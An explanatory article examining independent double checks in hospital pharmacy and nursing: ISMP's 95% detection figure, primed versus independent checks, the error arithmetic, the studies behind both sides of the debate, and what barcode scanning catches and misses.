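# Independent double-checking and the overloaded lone checker, from pharmacy to human approval of AI outputs

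## What an independent check is and how its value is calculated

An independent double check is a safety procedure in which a second person works out an answer without knowing the first person's result, and the two then compare. Hospitals use it mainly for high-alert medications, which are drugs such as insulin, opioids and chemotherapy that do serious harm when given incorrectly. Looser versions, in which a second person only reviews the work before it takes effect, are used in radiology, laboratory screening and, more recently, software, where a person approves actions proposed by an AI system. Most measurements come from pharmacy and nursing, because researchers there can plant an error, such as a wrong vial, and count how many people notice it.

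The most quoted figure in the field comes from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit that studies medication errors. According to its 2019 article *Independent Double Checks*, independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors. How far to trust that figure depends on what the checker does and where in the process the check takes place.

### One order, from prescriber to bedside

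When a doctor in a large American hospital enters an order for an insulin infusion into the record system, software compares it with the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs. A second person first sees the order at order verification, when a pharmacist reviews it before anyone prepares or dispenses the drug. The pharmacist weighs the dose, route and frequency against the patient's age, weight and kidney function, according to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023). Inspectors expect this review for every order, with few exceptions. In most of Finland, however, the same paper found that pharmacists verify only selected orders, on weekdays, and that nurses can give the drug before a pharmacist verifies the order.

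The exceptions are mostly emergencies. A nurse can take a drug from the ward's automated dispensing cabinet "on override", which skips the pharmacist. According to the guidelines of ASHP, the professional society of American hospital pharmacists, the doctor or other licensed practitioner then judges in the pharmacist's place whether the order is appropriate, and may well be judging their own order.

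Next, a technician usually makes up the infusion bag, scanning the barcodes of the drug and the diluent, and a pharmacist checks the ingredients, quantities and expiry dates. ASHP wants the pharmacist to see the ingredients before they go into the bag. In an older shortcut, the "syringe pullback", the technician injects the drug and then draws the empty syringe back to the mark to show how much went in, so the pharmacist sees only the amount the technician remembers injecting.

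When a pharmacist prepares the bag, the rule about a second person may not apply. At dispensing, ASHP's minimum is that pharmacists check their own work and a second person checks high-alert products. David U (2003) reported in *Double-Checking* that in Canada, pharmacists' own computer entries usually got no second check, and that drugs could leave the pharmacy with no second check when one pharmacist covered the night or weekend.

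On 14 August 2026, four patients having joint replacements at a Nashville hospital received potassium phosphate instead of the anaesthetic mepivacaine. RedState's *'Something Bad is Going to Happen'* (2026) reports that state investigators found a technician had taken the wrong, similar-looking vials, and that the system allowed an override when the drug would not scan properly. A second technician then filled the syringes and labelled them as mepivacaine without checking the vials. The pharmacist's final verification took about 29 seconds. Scanning the finished syringes would not have helped because a scanner reads the label, and ASHP warns that bedside scanning cannot detect a pharmacy label on the wrong drug. Once the syringes were labelled, the pharmacist was effectively a lone checker, a person whose review is the only check between an output and its effect. NewsChannel 5's *One week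 after drug mix-up caused catastrophic complications in 4 patients* reported that the hospital now requires a second trained pharmacist for the final check of spinal drugs.

At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the bag and sets the pump. The hospital may require a second nurse for an insulin infusion, but for most drugs the nurse works alone with the scanner. Hospitals differ on which drugs need a second nurse. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 97% of respondents required a double check for injected chemotherapy, but when the researchers asked an open question about other specific drugs, only 16 of 64 hospitals named insulin. Fewer people remain to catch a mistake at the bedside than at any earlier stage, and *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* describes errors at this stage as the least likely to be caught before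 they reach the patient.

### Four procedures that go by the name of a check

In a strict independent double check, as Dueck described it for Canadian nurses in 2006, a colleague who doesn't know the first result repeats the preparatory steps and reaches their own figure. The two people compare figures and settle any discrepancy before the patient gets anything. In a primed check, the first person tells or shows the checker what to expect.

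Suppose a patient's blood sugar calls for 8 units of insulin on the ward's dosing table, but the nurse reads the wrong row and draws up 5. In a primed check, the nurse shows a colleague the syringe and vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?", which is ISMP's example of how not to do it. The colleague correctly confirms that the syringe holds 5 units of insulin but doesn't catch that the dose should be 8.

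In the independent version, the nurse hands over the chart, the vial and the syringe and asks whether the drug and dose are right for this patient, without naming either, as WA Health's *Independent double checks* suggests. The colleague reads the blood sugar, finds a dose of 8 in the table, and then reads 5 on the syringe, so someone has to explain the difference.

Even this version contains a step that is not independent. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, separate three activities that hospitals treat as one. The first is generating information, such as calculating a dose or counting pills, which a second person can do from scratch. The second is comparing two pieces of information, such as a label and an order. The checker has to read one before the other, and the first creates an expectation about the second, so the check cannot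 be fully independent. For this reason, they would drop the term "primed check" and have people describe the procedure instead. The third is the plausibility review, in which a professional uses their own knowledge to judge whether an order makes sense. Most of a pharmacist's order verification is plausibility review.

In a case David U describes in his column, two pharmacists calculated a dose correctly but the comparison step failed. The first calculated the volume of interferon for an infant as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68. The second repeated the calculation and also got 0.068, but misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068.

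Self-checking means reviewing one's own completed work. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* says all staff should do it at every stage, even when somebody else will check afterwards, and suggests that people who work alone put some separation between doing the task and checking it. ISMP Canada's *Independent Double Checks* (2016) accepts a full self-check when no one else is available, but warns that it is more open to bias than an independent check.

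Mere co-signing adds a second signature without defining the mental work it requires. At one English hospital trust described in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, the policy intended the second signature to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but the nurses thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe. On the children's wards in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a two-signature rule had produced primed checks that the observers judged "performative at best". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, point out that studies often count a documented second check as compliance, although a signature cannot show whether the second nurse worked anything out.

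### The arithmetic

A checker's detection rate is the share of errors that the checker catches. The miss rate, which Pharmacy Times (2003) calls the "checking error rate", is the share that the checker lets through, so it equals one minus the detection rate. A false alarm is a correct item that the checker stops.

The value of a check then follows from one multiplication:

errors that get through = original error rate × miss rate

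In ISMP's example, 10% of doses are wrong and the checker catches 95% of the errors. Out of 1,000 doses, 100 are wrong, and the checker catches 95 of those and misses 5. The error rate after the check is therefore 0.5% (10% × 5%). The 10% is only an illustration, but it is plausible. *Medication-related adverse events in health care* gives estimates of errors in about 7% of prescriptions and in 19.1% of opportunities for error when staff give drugs.

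An older version of the calculation, in David U's column, multiplies a 5% dispensing error rate by a 5% miss rate to get 0.25%. This is correct, but because the two rates match, readers may think it means that two people who each go wrong one time in twenty will both go wrong one time in four hundred. The first rate is how often one person makes a mistake and the second is how often another person overlooks it, so there is no reason for them to be equal.

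The formula omits false alarms, although they take time. If the checker in ISMP's example also stopped 2% of correct doses (an invented figure), there would be 18 needless stops alongside the 95 useful ones. If only one dose in the thousand were wrong, the same checker would make about 20 needless stops and catch at most one error.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate, and published detection rates vary widely. The figures below come from ISMP's own list of studies, except for those from a 2026 trial. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) randomised the conditions under which 82 nurses gave simulated doses, some with hidden errors.

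| What the researchers tested | Detection rate | What remains of a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two nurses, wrong vial, sepsis simulation (2018) | 100% | 0% |
| Planted errors in pharmacy orders and medication carts (2001) | 95% | 0.5% |
| Second nurse, wrong patient, checklist with a prompt to verify identity (2010) | 80% | 2.0% |
| Two nurses checking independently (2026 trial) | 77.7% | 2.2% |
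| One nurse checking alone (2026 trial) | 66.3% | 3.4% |
| Two nurses, wrong weight-based dose, sepsis simulation (2018) | 33% | 6.7% |
| Second nurse, wrong patient, checklist without the prompt (2010) | 15% | 8.5% |

A detection rate is specific to one check and one kind of error. Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) retells an anonymous, unverified story about a nurse who had drawn insulin into the syringe meant for a diuretic. The colleague who came to co-sign checked the patient, the order, the blood sugar and the label on the insulin vial, and all were correct. Nobody had asked the colleague to check the syringe's contents, so the detection rate for this error was zero, however careful the colleague was.

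The 2026 trial also shows that the value of a check depends on what it is compared with, which the 10% to 0.5% example doesn't show. One nurse checking alone missed 33.7% of the errors, and two nurses missed 22.3%. Adding the second nurse therefore cut missed errors by about a third, which is useful but far less than the 95% reduction in the example.

### What the 0.5% takes for granted

The share of doses that are wrong and get past the checker is, by definition, the share that are wrong times the fraction of those that the checker misses. But the 5% can be wrong, because it was measured in one place and ISMP's example applies it in another. Applying it there requires three assumptions.

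One assumption is that the checker fails independently of the person who made the mistake. The 95% in the pharmacy study came from errors that researchers had planted. A real error often has a cause, such as a misleading label or a decimal point that barely shows on the screen, and that cause is usually still there when the checker arrives. If what fooled the first person tends to fool the second, the checker will miss a larger share of real errors than of planted ones. How much larger depends on how strongly the two people's mistakes are linked.

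The calculation also assumes that the detection rate holds at any load. According to ISMP's list of studies, the 95% rate was unaffected by workload or time on shift, but the same article describes lack of time as a strong, recurring theme in studies of failed checks. If a busy afternoon lowers detection from 95% to 90%, twice as many errors reach patients, even though the checker's rate still looks very good.

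The calculation also counts every caught error as corrected. ISMP lists deference to authority among the common reasons checks fail, including cases where one person suspects an error and the other talks them out of it. If one in ten correct warnings did not lead to a correction, 14 or 15 wrong doses per thousand would get through instead of 5.

The same 2001 research that produced the 95% figure also provides a rough test of all this. Pharmacists examined 5,700 completed prescriptions awaiting pickup in community pharmacies and found errors in 4.2% of them. If every prescription had already passed a check that caught 95% of errors, 84% would have been wrong beforehand (4.2 divided by 0.05), which is not believable. Either many of them had never had such a check, or the checks in daily use were much weaker than the one in the experiment.

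The main views on checking differ on which of these assumptions to repair. ISMP recommends using few checks and making them truly independent. Critics of routine double-checking doubt that busy wards can achieve that independence, and would rather replace routine checks with engineered controls such as barcode scanners and pumps that block dangerous doses. Such a hard stop doesn't depend on a junior nurse speaking up, provided staff cannot override it as they could in Nashville. A third group focuses on workload and would cap how much any one checker handles in a shift.

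## The case for a few checks, each done independently

In the 2019 article that gives the 95% figure, ISMP calls the manual double check a weaker way of reducing errors and complains that hospitals often use it as a quick fix. It still thinks the check is worth the time if hospitals reserve it for the riskiest steps, have the second person work independently, and never make it the only safeguard. It does not recommend a double check for every high-alert drug, every child or every high-risk task.

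### Deciding what to check

The argument for few checks is mostly about time. A proper check takes a second qualified person away from their own patients, and if a ward requires more checks than its staff have time for, the staff will rush all of them, including the ones that matter most. Pharmacy Times warned in 2003 that too many checkpoints dilute the process, but it made an exception for unlicensed staff, saying a licensed colleague should verify their work every time.

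ISMP wants hospitals to decide which checks to keep by asking what each one is supposed to catch and whether something else would catch it better. A barcode scanner catches the wrong drug, dose or patient at the bedside more reliably than a colleague does, but a second person may be the best option for catching a wrongly programmed infusion pump or a mixed-up line. Patient Safety Solutions (2024), a weekly column on hospital safety, describes a treatment area that had no scanner, where a second person could have done the check instead. It also reports that ISMP and its Canadian sister organisation still list independent checks as an option for high-alert drugs, but both stress limiting them.

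ISMP's most useful example is from chemotherapy, where the dose often depends on the patient's body surface area. A hospital may require a nurse to recalculate that area after the prescriber, the record system, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have already calculated or checked it. But there may be no check that the drug belongs to this cycle and this day of the treatment plan. ISMP would rather add that check, preferably in the pharmacy, than have someone calculate the same number again. It expects staff to object, because people tend to think their own unit does exactly the right amount of checking.

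This reasoning is sensible, but none of the supporting studies ISMP lists compares wards that check a few drugs with wards that check many. *Medical error in neonatal units* (2026), a survey of 89 Italian units, offers some evidence against checking fewer drugs. Units that limited the second check of a drug's preparation to high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units that checked every drug.

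The result for units with no second check at all weakens that evidence against ISMP. Their odds were 1.65 times those of the units that checked everything, a difference small enough to be chance, and it is hard to see how checking some drugs could be worse than checking none. Perhaps units that had noticed many errors added checks on their most dangerous drugs, or perhaps the units that check only some drugs count errors more carefully. The comparison adjusted for no other differences between the units, so it can't show whether checking only some drugs is worse.

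Choosing checks by drug also leaves a gap, because nurses will follow a rule to double-check insulin only when they believe they are holding insulin. In the story that Lean Blog retells, the insulin was in a syringe meant for a diuretic, so a rule limited to high-alert drugs would not have prompted anyone to check it. Storing insulin away from other vials might have prevented the mix-up.

### Errors from within a person and errors from the surroundings

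ISMP classifies errors by source. Endogenous errors arise within one person, from a random lapse such as a miscalculation, while exogenous errors arise from the surroundings, such as a confusing label or a complicated task. David U's column *Double-Checking* draws the same distinction, citing John Senders, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto.

Suppose a nurse works out a volume of 21 mL and writes down 12. A colleague who starts again from the order would have to make the same slip to agree, which will rarely happen. Now suppose a vial's label prints the total contents in large type and the concentration in small type. Both nurses, working independently, may take the large number for the concentration, do the arithmetic correctly and get the same wrong answer. Their agreement will then make them more confident in it.

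Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 errors are personal slips and 20 come from the surroundings, and that a second person catches 95% of the slips but 40% of the others. Then 4 slips and 12 of the other errors get through, so the surroundings cause a fifth of all errors but three quarters of those that reach patients. If a third checker caught the same proportions of what remained, about 7 errors would still get through, nearly all of them caused by the surroundings. ISMP gives no real detection rates for the two kinds, so the true proportions are unknown.

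ISMP has a rule against using checks to patch a badly designed process because a second checker helps least with the errors that bad design produces. Anthony Grasha, the University of Cincinnati psychologist whose research supplied much of the evidence for the 95% figure, told David U that the most important step was to remove these traps from the workplace, such as poor screen contrast and badly defined letters. The interferon case involved both kinds of error: one pharmacist made a typing slip, and another missed it after misreading the number on the screen.

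Before hospitals add a human check, ISMP wants them to consider physical barriers, standard procedures, barcode scanning and computer alerts that staff cannot click past. When a check catches an error, the hospital should use that finding to fix the process. For nurses who have to work alone, ISMP Canada suggests prefilled syringes, single-dose packages and separate storage for high-alert drugs. Patient Safety Solutions' *What is the Evidence on Double Checks?* (2012) classes the double check as a "weak" measure, only slightly better than the weakest, but still recommends it for drugs such as insulin and heparin.

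### Working separately, from a specific checklist

ISMP's first rule for the check itself is independence. In its chemotherapy example, a pharmacist recalculates the dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order before comparing it with the syringe. The rule is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see. A checker who starts from a colleague's answer is likely to follow the colleague's reasoning, including any mistake in it.

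Patient Safety Solutions would also separate the two people in time and place. In theory, the checker then need not know whose work it is, and so isn't tempted to defer to a senior colleague. But most wards have too few people for this, according to the column. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence essential, and three quarters preferred to do the check together.

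It is hard to find out how much independence adds. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* (2019) concedes that none of the 13 studies in the review it was answering compared error rates under independent and primed checks.

The closest thing to a test is a 2010 simulation from Toronto, which ISMP cites for its rules on checklists. Ten nurses from an outpatient chemotherapy unit worked in a laboratory set up like their clinic, where actors played patients and interrupted the nurses. Each nurse checked 14 infusion pumps that an actor playing another nurse had programmed. They used the unit's existing checklist for seven pumps and a new one for the other seven.

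Under the old checklist, the second nurse was supposed to copy the settings from the pump before looking at the order. But the list began with the total dose and the duration, which don't appear on the pump, so nurses looked at the order or the label first and then knew what to expect on the screen. The new checklist put the pump's settings first, in the sequence the pump displays them. It also included a step for comparing the name and record number on the patient's wristband with the drug label, and a printed "STOP!" as a prompt to consider whether the order made sense.

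| Planted error | Caught with old checklist | Caught with new checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Pump programmed wrongly | 54 of 60 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Wrong patient | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Label does not match the order | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Order clinically wrong for the patient | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The wrong-patient result is the best evidence for any of ISMP's design rules. One specific line on a form produced it, and the check took no longer even though the nurse now had to walk to the bedside (1 minute 55 seconds on average, against 2 minutes 16). Both checklists told nurses to compare the label with the order but didn't say which details to compare, and nurses missed about half of the mismatches between the two. ISMP therefore wants checklists to name the exact items to check, in the order people do the work and in the words used on the equipment.

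The result for pump settings is a problem for ISMP because it does not support the idea that more independence means more errors caught. The new checklist was supposed to make that part of the check more independent, but detection fell from 90% to 80%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that they had only moved the bias, because a nurse who had copied a wrong number from the pump now expected to find that number on the order. The same effect would follow from Pfeiffer and colleagues' objection to fully independent comparisons. However, ten nurses are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the experiment changed the sequence of reading rather than what a colleague told the checker.

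### Asking whether the drug makes sense

A checker who only compares the syringe with the order will miss errors in the order itself. ISMP therefore wants both people to ask whether the drug suits the patient's diagnosis, whether the dose is right for the patient's weight, age and test results, and whether the route is safe. It calls this a "cognitive review" and says double checks often lack it.

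In the Toronto simulation, the nurses missed all 30 of the clinically wrong orders with a printed reminder to stop and think, just as they had without it. Patient Safety Solutions recommended ISMP's questions and reported this failure in the same column.

The two can be partly reconciled. "Does the drug's indication match the patient's diagnosis?" gives a busy nurse two facts to compare, which "Does this order make sense to you?" does not. ISMP's questions might therefore work where the general reminder failed, but none of the studies ISMP lists tested them. The Toronto researchers suspected a deeper problem, that people matching numbers line by line can't easily switch to clinical judgement, and they suggested separating the two tasks. If they are right, a pharmacist reviewing the order earlier is better placed to catch a bad order than a nurse halfway down a checklist.

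### Where the 95% comes from

David U writes in his column that people find about 95% of mistakes when checking others' work. He cites a 2001 technical report from Grasha's laboratory and a journal article by Campbell and Facchinetti on tracking dispensing errors with control charts. According to Pharmacy Times, independent checkers found between 93% and 97% of the artificial errors that researchers put into simulated pharmacy orders and medication carts.

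Those numbers are impressive, and planting errors is the only practical way to get them, since nobody knows how many real errors a ward or pharmacy contains. But the Toronto researchers pointed out that the frequently cited study behind the 93% to 97% range didn't describe how people had performed the checks. Without that description, a hospital can't tell what to copy to get the same result.

In its 2019 list, ISMP also cites Campbell's study as showing that an error rate fell from 5% to 0.25%. The same figures appear in the multiplication in David U's column, so the fall may have been calculated from the detection rate rather than counted.

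The other pharmacy figures come from audits of real work. Besides the prescriptions awaiting pickup, pharmacists checked 15,600 completed prescription forms against the attached labels and found discrepancies in 2.6%, about half of which could have mattered clinically. This shows that checking finished work afresh uncovers errors, which supports ISMP's position. But the detection rate is unknown, because the auditors presumably missed some errors too.

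### Two nurses and a simulated patient

The only randomised trial on ISMP's list is a sepsis simulation by Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018), *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*. They randomised 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to give a simulated adult patient either insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, or the sedative midazolam, which required only one. Both scenarios contained a wrong vial and a wrong dose. With a single check, 54% caught the wrong vial and 9% caught the wrong dose, compared with 100% and 33% with a double check.

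The difference between the two errors makes sense because a second nurse makes it more likely that someone will read the label and catch the wrong vial. But catching a wrong weight-based dose requires redoing the calculation, and a second nurse doesn't help if both skip it. Even with the double check, 14 of 21 pairs missed the wrong dose.

The trial was small, and Koyama and colleagues report wide confidence intervals for it in the systematic review that ISMP was answering. For the dosing error, the odds of detection were 5 times as high with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 27.7, so the result is compatible with no benefit. For the wrong vial, the interval ran from 1.0 to 408.5, which suggests a real benefit but leaves its size very uncertain. The 100% detection rate is just as uncertain, because a double check that missed one wrong vial in ten would still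 get a perfect score from 21 pairs about one time in nine.

The two groups used different drugs, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, because nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the policy says. On the other hand, 4 of the 22 pairs in the single-check group double-checked anyway, which would make the difference look smaller than it was. ISMP also acknowledges that in some pairs the less experienced nurse correctly suspected an error but the more experienced one talked them out of acting on it, so the second person made things worse.

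### Checking in a test and checking at work

People in a simulation know that researchers are watching them, and may well guess that the study is about mistakes. The Toronto nurses each faced 13 planted errors on seven pumps with each checklist. Anyone who finds a mistake on the first pump will look harder at the second, whereas a nurse on an ordinary shift may go for weeks without finding one. Detection rates from planted errors are therefore probably too high, at least for errors that a careful look would reveal.

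But people don't always check carefully, even in a test. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025) tested staff on planted errors in a simulation of giving opioids, and only 55% noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form. The median participant carried out one of the seven steps in the double check. Simulations can also be unfair to checkers, who don't know the patients as a nurse would on their own ward.

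The larger difficulty is that the researchers choose which errors to plant. The Toronto study reported that nurses caught 38% of errors with the old checklist and 55% with the new one, averages that weight the four error types equally. Counting every planted error once gives 51% and 58%, because more than 40% of the planted errors were wrong pump settings, which nurses caught easily with either list. This change in the mix of errors is enough to shrink the improvement from 17 percentage points to 8.

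A hospital therefore can't apply the 95%, or any other single rate from these studies, to its own wards. In the Douglass trial, the same pairs of nurses, doing the same kind of check, caught one error 100% of the time and another 33% of the time. ISMP advises hospitals to monitor whether staff do the checks and do them as designed. That is useful, but it would not reveal a gap like this one. To find it, a hospital would have to plant errors of the kinds it most fears and count how many its staff catch.

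## The case against routine double-checking

ISMP defends selective, independent double checks, but on many wards the checks are frequent and the second nurse usually hears the answer before looking. Critics argue that such checks take a great deal of nursing time and prevent few errors. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Johanna Westbrook (2026), a health-systems researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, traces the practice to American hospitals of the 1960s, which borrowed redundancy from engineering without testing whether it reduced errors on wards. She has formed a coalition of children's hospitals, clinicians, policymakers and consumers that wants to end mandatory double checks.

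### What nurses did in a Sydney children's hospital

Much of the critics' case rests on a study that Westbrook's team carried out in 2016 in a 340-bed children's hospital. Observers with nursing or pharmacy training shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' records with the children's charts. Any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except for errors of timing.

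Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses and included detailed instructions and a flow chart for doing one. Nurses checked 36 of the doses independently (1.0%). In 3,296 cases (92.5%) they did a primed check, meaning the first nurse revealed at least one detail to the second, and in 231 cases (6.5%) the check was incomplete or missing.

| Hospital policy | Doses | Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
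|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check required | 3,563 | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Check optional | 1,577 | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

An odds ratio below 1 means errors were less likely with a double check. Where policy required the check, the interval includes 1, so the study found no significant link between checking and errors. It also found no significant link between checking and the potential severity of errors (0.86, 0.65 to 1.15).

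That is a disappointing result for thousands of checks, but it doesn't prove that they had no effect. From a baseline of 71 errors per 100 doses, the interval includes anything between a fall to about 61 and a rise to about 75. The comparison group was also only 231 doses, which were not randomly selected. If nurses tended to skip the check on doses they considered safe, the unchecked doses were easier to get right, which would hide some of the benefit of checking.

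The error rate was above 70%, but most of the errors were minor. Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine* puts the share with moderate to serious potential severity at 11% to 13%. Some errors, such as an infusion that ran too fast, may have happened after the second nurse had finished checking.

Where the check was optional, nurses asked for one on 416 doses, and these had fewer errors, mainly fewer wrong doses. Westbrook wants nurses to decide when a second check is worthwhile, and this result seems to support her. But the nurses who asked were more likely to be in their first two years of practice, doing only one thing at a time, working after 6 pm and giving a non-oral drug. A nurse with one task on a quiet evening may well make fewer mistakes even without a second check.

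The analysis adjusted for those differences, but it couldn't adjust for how careful each nurse was or how difficult each dose seemed. It could also have underestimated the benefit, because nurses who asked for help when they were unsure would have been asking about the harder doses. Only 7 of the 416 optional checks were independent, so if the benefit is real, even a primed check can help, which neither side of the debate has much reason to expect.

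The study included too few independent checks to show whether they work. At the hospital's usual error rate, the 36 independently checked doses would contain about 26 errors, perhaps three of them serious. Even if independent checks had cut errors by a sixth, a sample that small would not have revealed it. The researchers pooled the 36 with the primed checks and said the value of independence remained an open question.

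The time and money spent on double-checking are clearer. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time the first nurse spent finding someone. At an estimated 1,800 doses a day, that adds up to 133 nurse-hours a day. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) converts this to about £1.3 million a year for one hospital. Westbrook's 2026 article gives about 300 hours a day, based on more than 3,000 doses. At 6.4 minutes per check, nearly every one of those doses would need a check to reach that total, so the lower estimate is safer.

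### Why nurses skip or dilute the check

Nurses mostly believe in double-checking, so indifference doesn't explain the 1%. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of what makes nurses follow or skip it, and most of the reasons concern the ward rather than the nurse. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% named interruptions as a barrier, 83% named staff shortages and high workload, and 65% said the lack of a second nurse made checks less likely.

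Nurses also ration checks by informally assessing risk. In Dutch hospitals, they said they were more likely to ask for a check when the calculation was hard or the patient's condition complex, and less likely when they knew the drug well. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it can't catch mistakes that a nurse makes confidently.

Observers at a British children's hospital found that nurses completed 11 of 15 double-checking steps at least 90% of the time. But they independently checked the dose calculation, the step where an independent check is easiest to do, only 30% of the time.

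Even when two nurses do check, they may miss the mistake. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when the nurses double-checked the drug, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. Resuscitation is about the hardest setting for checking in a hospital, so the result is weak evidence about checks on a quiet drug round.

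The usual remedy is training, and it can fail badly. A Malaysian neonatal unit gave its nurses feedback, lectures, posters and a written procedure. A year after the first observations, the share of doses for which a second nurse checked the calculation had fallen from 79.3% to 4.7%. Zhao and colleagues report that this happened because nurses often couldn't find a colleague or didn't want to interrupt a busy one, and more training would not have changed that.

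Clearer policies might help a little. Halligan and colleagues obtained usable policies from 82 English hospital trusts and found that 63% called for an independent check, but only 26% explained how to do one or why independence mattered. Only 4% of the 48 medication safety officers they surveyed said that practice always followed policy. But the Sydney hospital had the kind of detailed policy that most English trusts lack, and its nurses still did almost no independent checks.

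One project in Zhao and colleagues' review went much better. An American children's hospital wanted a second person to verify infusion pump programming for children having anaesthesia during scans. It added the check to the pause the team already took before each procedure, and adjusted the process over 24 rounds of testing. Verification rose from 0% to 90%, staff caught four programming errors, and the hospital reported little delay. This was one check on one risky task, with the second person already in the room, so it supports ISMP's advice more than it supports abolishing double-checks.

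### Thirteen studies and two readings of them

Koyama, Westbrook and colleagues searched for every study up to October 2018 that compared double with single checking in hospitals or measured how often nurses did the required check. In their review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), they found 13 studies and rated three as good. They concluded that there was insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm, though none of the studies had measured harm.

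Of the three good studies, one measured only how often nurses did the checks. Another, by Härkänen and colleagues in a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were less than half as high with a double check (odds ratio 0.44, confidence interval 0.27 to 0.72), though the checks were not assigned at random. The third was the Douglass simulation.

Two of the other studies were randomised trials on real wards. Kruse and colleagues (1992) followed 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for older patients, and found 2.12 errors per thousand doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The difference was significant, but it amounts to one error avoided for roughly every 1,160 doses. If each check took one minute, a second nurse would spend about 19 hours to prevent one error, or 124 hours at the Sydney average of 6.4 minutes. Koyama and colleagues add that only about 1% to 4% of errors cause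 harm. However, the trial relied partly on incident reports, which miss most errors, so the checks probably prevented more errors than the results show.

The second ward trial, by Modic and colleagues (2016), covered 5,238 insulin injections. Nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records of the single-check group. Using different methods for the two groups favoured double-checking. Even so, the difference in errors was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the same nurse giving many injections (0.85, 0.59 to 1.21).

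ISMP published a reply within weeks. It accepted that most of the studies were weak, but argued that all seven that had tested for a link between double-checking and errors found fewer errors with a double check. That claim overstates the evidence. In a study of 12 rural hospitals by Cochran and colleagues, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient under double-checking, compared with 16 of 23 under single-checking. Those numbers are too small to show that double-checking is worse, but they don't show a reduction. ISMP also counted the insulin trial as evidence for double-checking without mentioning that its result depended on how the researchers detected errors.

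ISMP's other objections are stronger. More than half of the studies in the review looked at checks on all kinds of drugs, and ISMP counted only two that tested checks limited to high-alert drugs. The low average rate of harm is also a weak argument against checking an opioid infusion, because a mistake with an opioid is far more likely to hurt someone than one with a vitamin. The review therefore gives hospitals good reason to doubt blanket double-checking. But it includes few tests of the narrower policy that ISMP recommends, so ISMP can't cite much evidence for that policy either.

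The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both consider the research poor, want better trials, and think primed checks are a weak version of the procedure. ISMP itself opposes blanket double-checking. Koyama and colleagues said the evidence was too weak to recommend how, when or whether to double-check, but they didn't tell hospitals to stop.

ISMP and Westbrook's team disagree about what hospitals should do in the meantime. ISMP would keep a few compulsory checks and work on making them independent. Westbrook's team doubts that busy wards can ever do independent checks on a large scale, and in her 2026 article she would leave the decision to the nurse. ISMP has the better argument for a task like pump programming, where the American radiology project got the check to work, but the critics have the better argument about a rule that covers most of the drugs on a ward.

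### What barcodes catch and what they miss

The critics' alternative relies partly on machines. When a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, software compares both with the electronic order and warns of a mismatch. Zhao and colleagues describe Dutch hospitals where scanners and electronic records handled five of the seven steps in the double check. The software makes the comparison the same way for every dose, regardless of what a colleague says.

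The best-known evidence is *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, a study by Eric Poon's team at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The researchers watched nurses give about 14,000 doses on units with and without barcodes linked to an electronic medication record. According to Digital Health, non-timing errors occurred in 11.5% of doses without the system and 6.8% with it, a relative fall of 41.4%. Potential harm from those errors fell by 51%, according to Healthcare IT News' *Bar code tech and eMAR significantly reduce medication errors*. Mistakes in copying orders disappeared, probably because of the electronic record rather than the scanner.

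With barcodes, about one dose in fifteen still contained an error. A scanner identifies the product and the patient, but it can't detect whether the nurse has drawn up the wrong volume from a correctly scanned vial, set the pump to the wrong rate or connected the wrong line. Mislabelled syringes like those in Nashville will also pass. The volume matters most for children, whose doses often depend on weight and come from vials that hold more than one child needs.

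Barcodes may also get credit for improvements they didn't cause. *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* reports that a hospital pharmacy's densing errors fell by 44%, from 0.0063% at the start of a technology programme to 0.0035% after barcodes were introduced. Wrong-drug errors fell by 57%. But compared with the programme's middle stage, only errors of technique had fallen significantly, so much of the improvement may have come before the barcodes.

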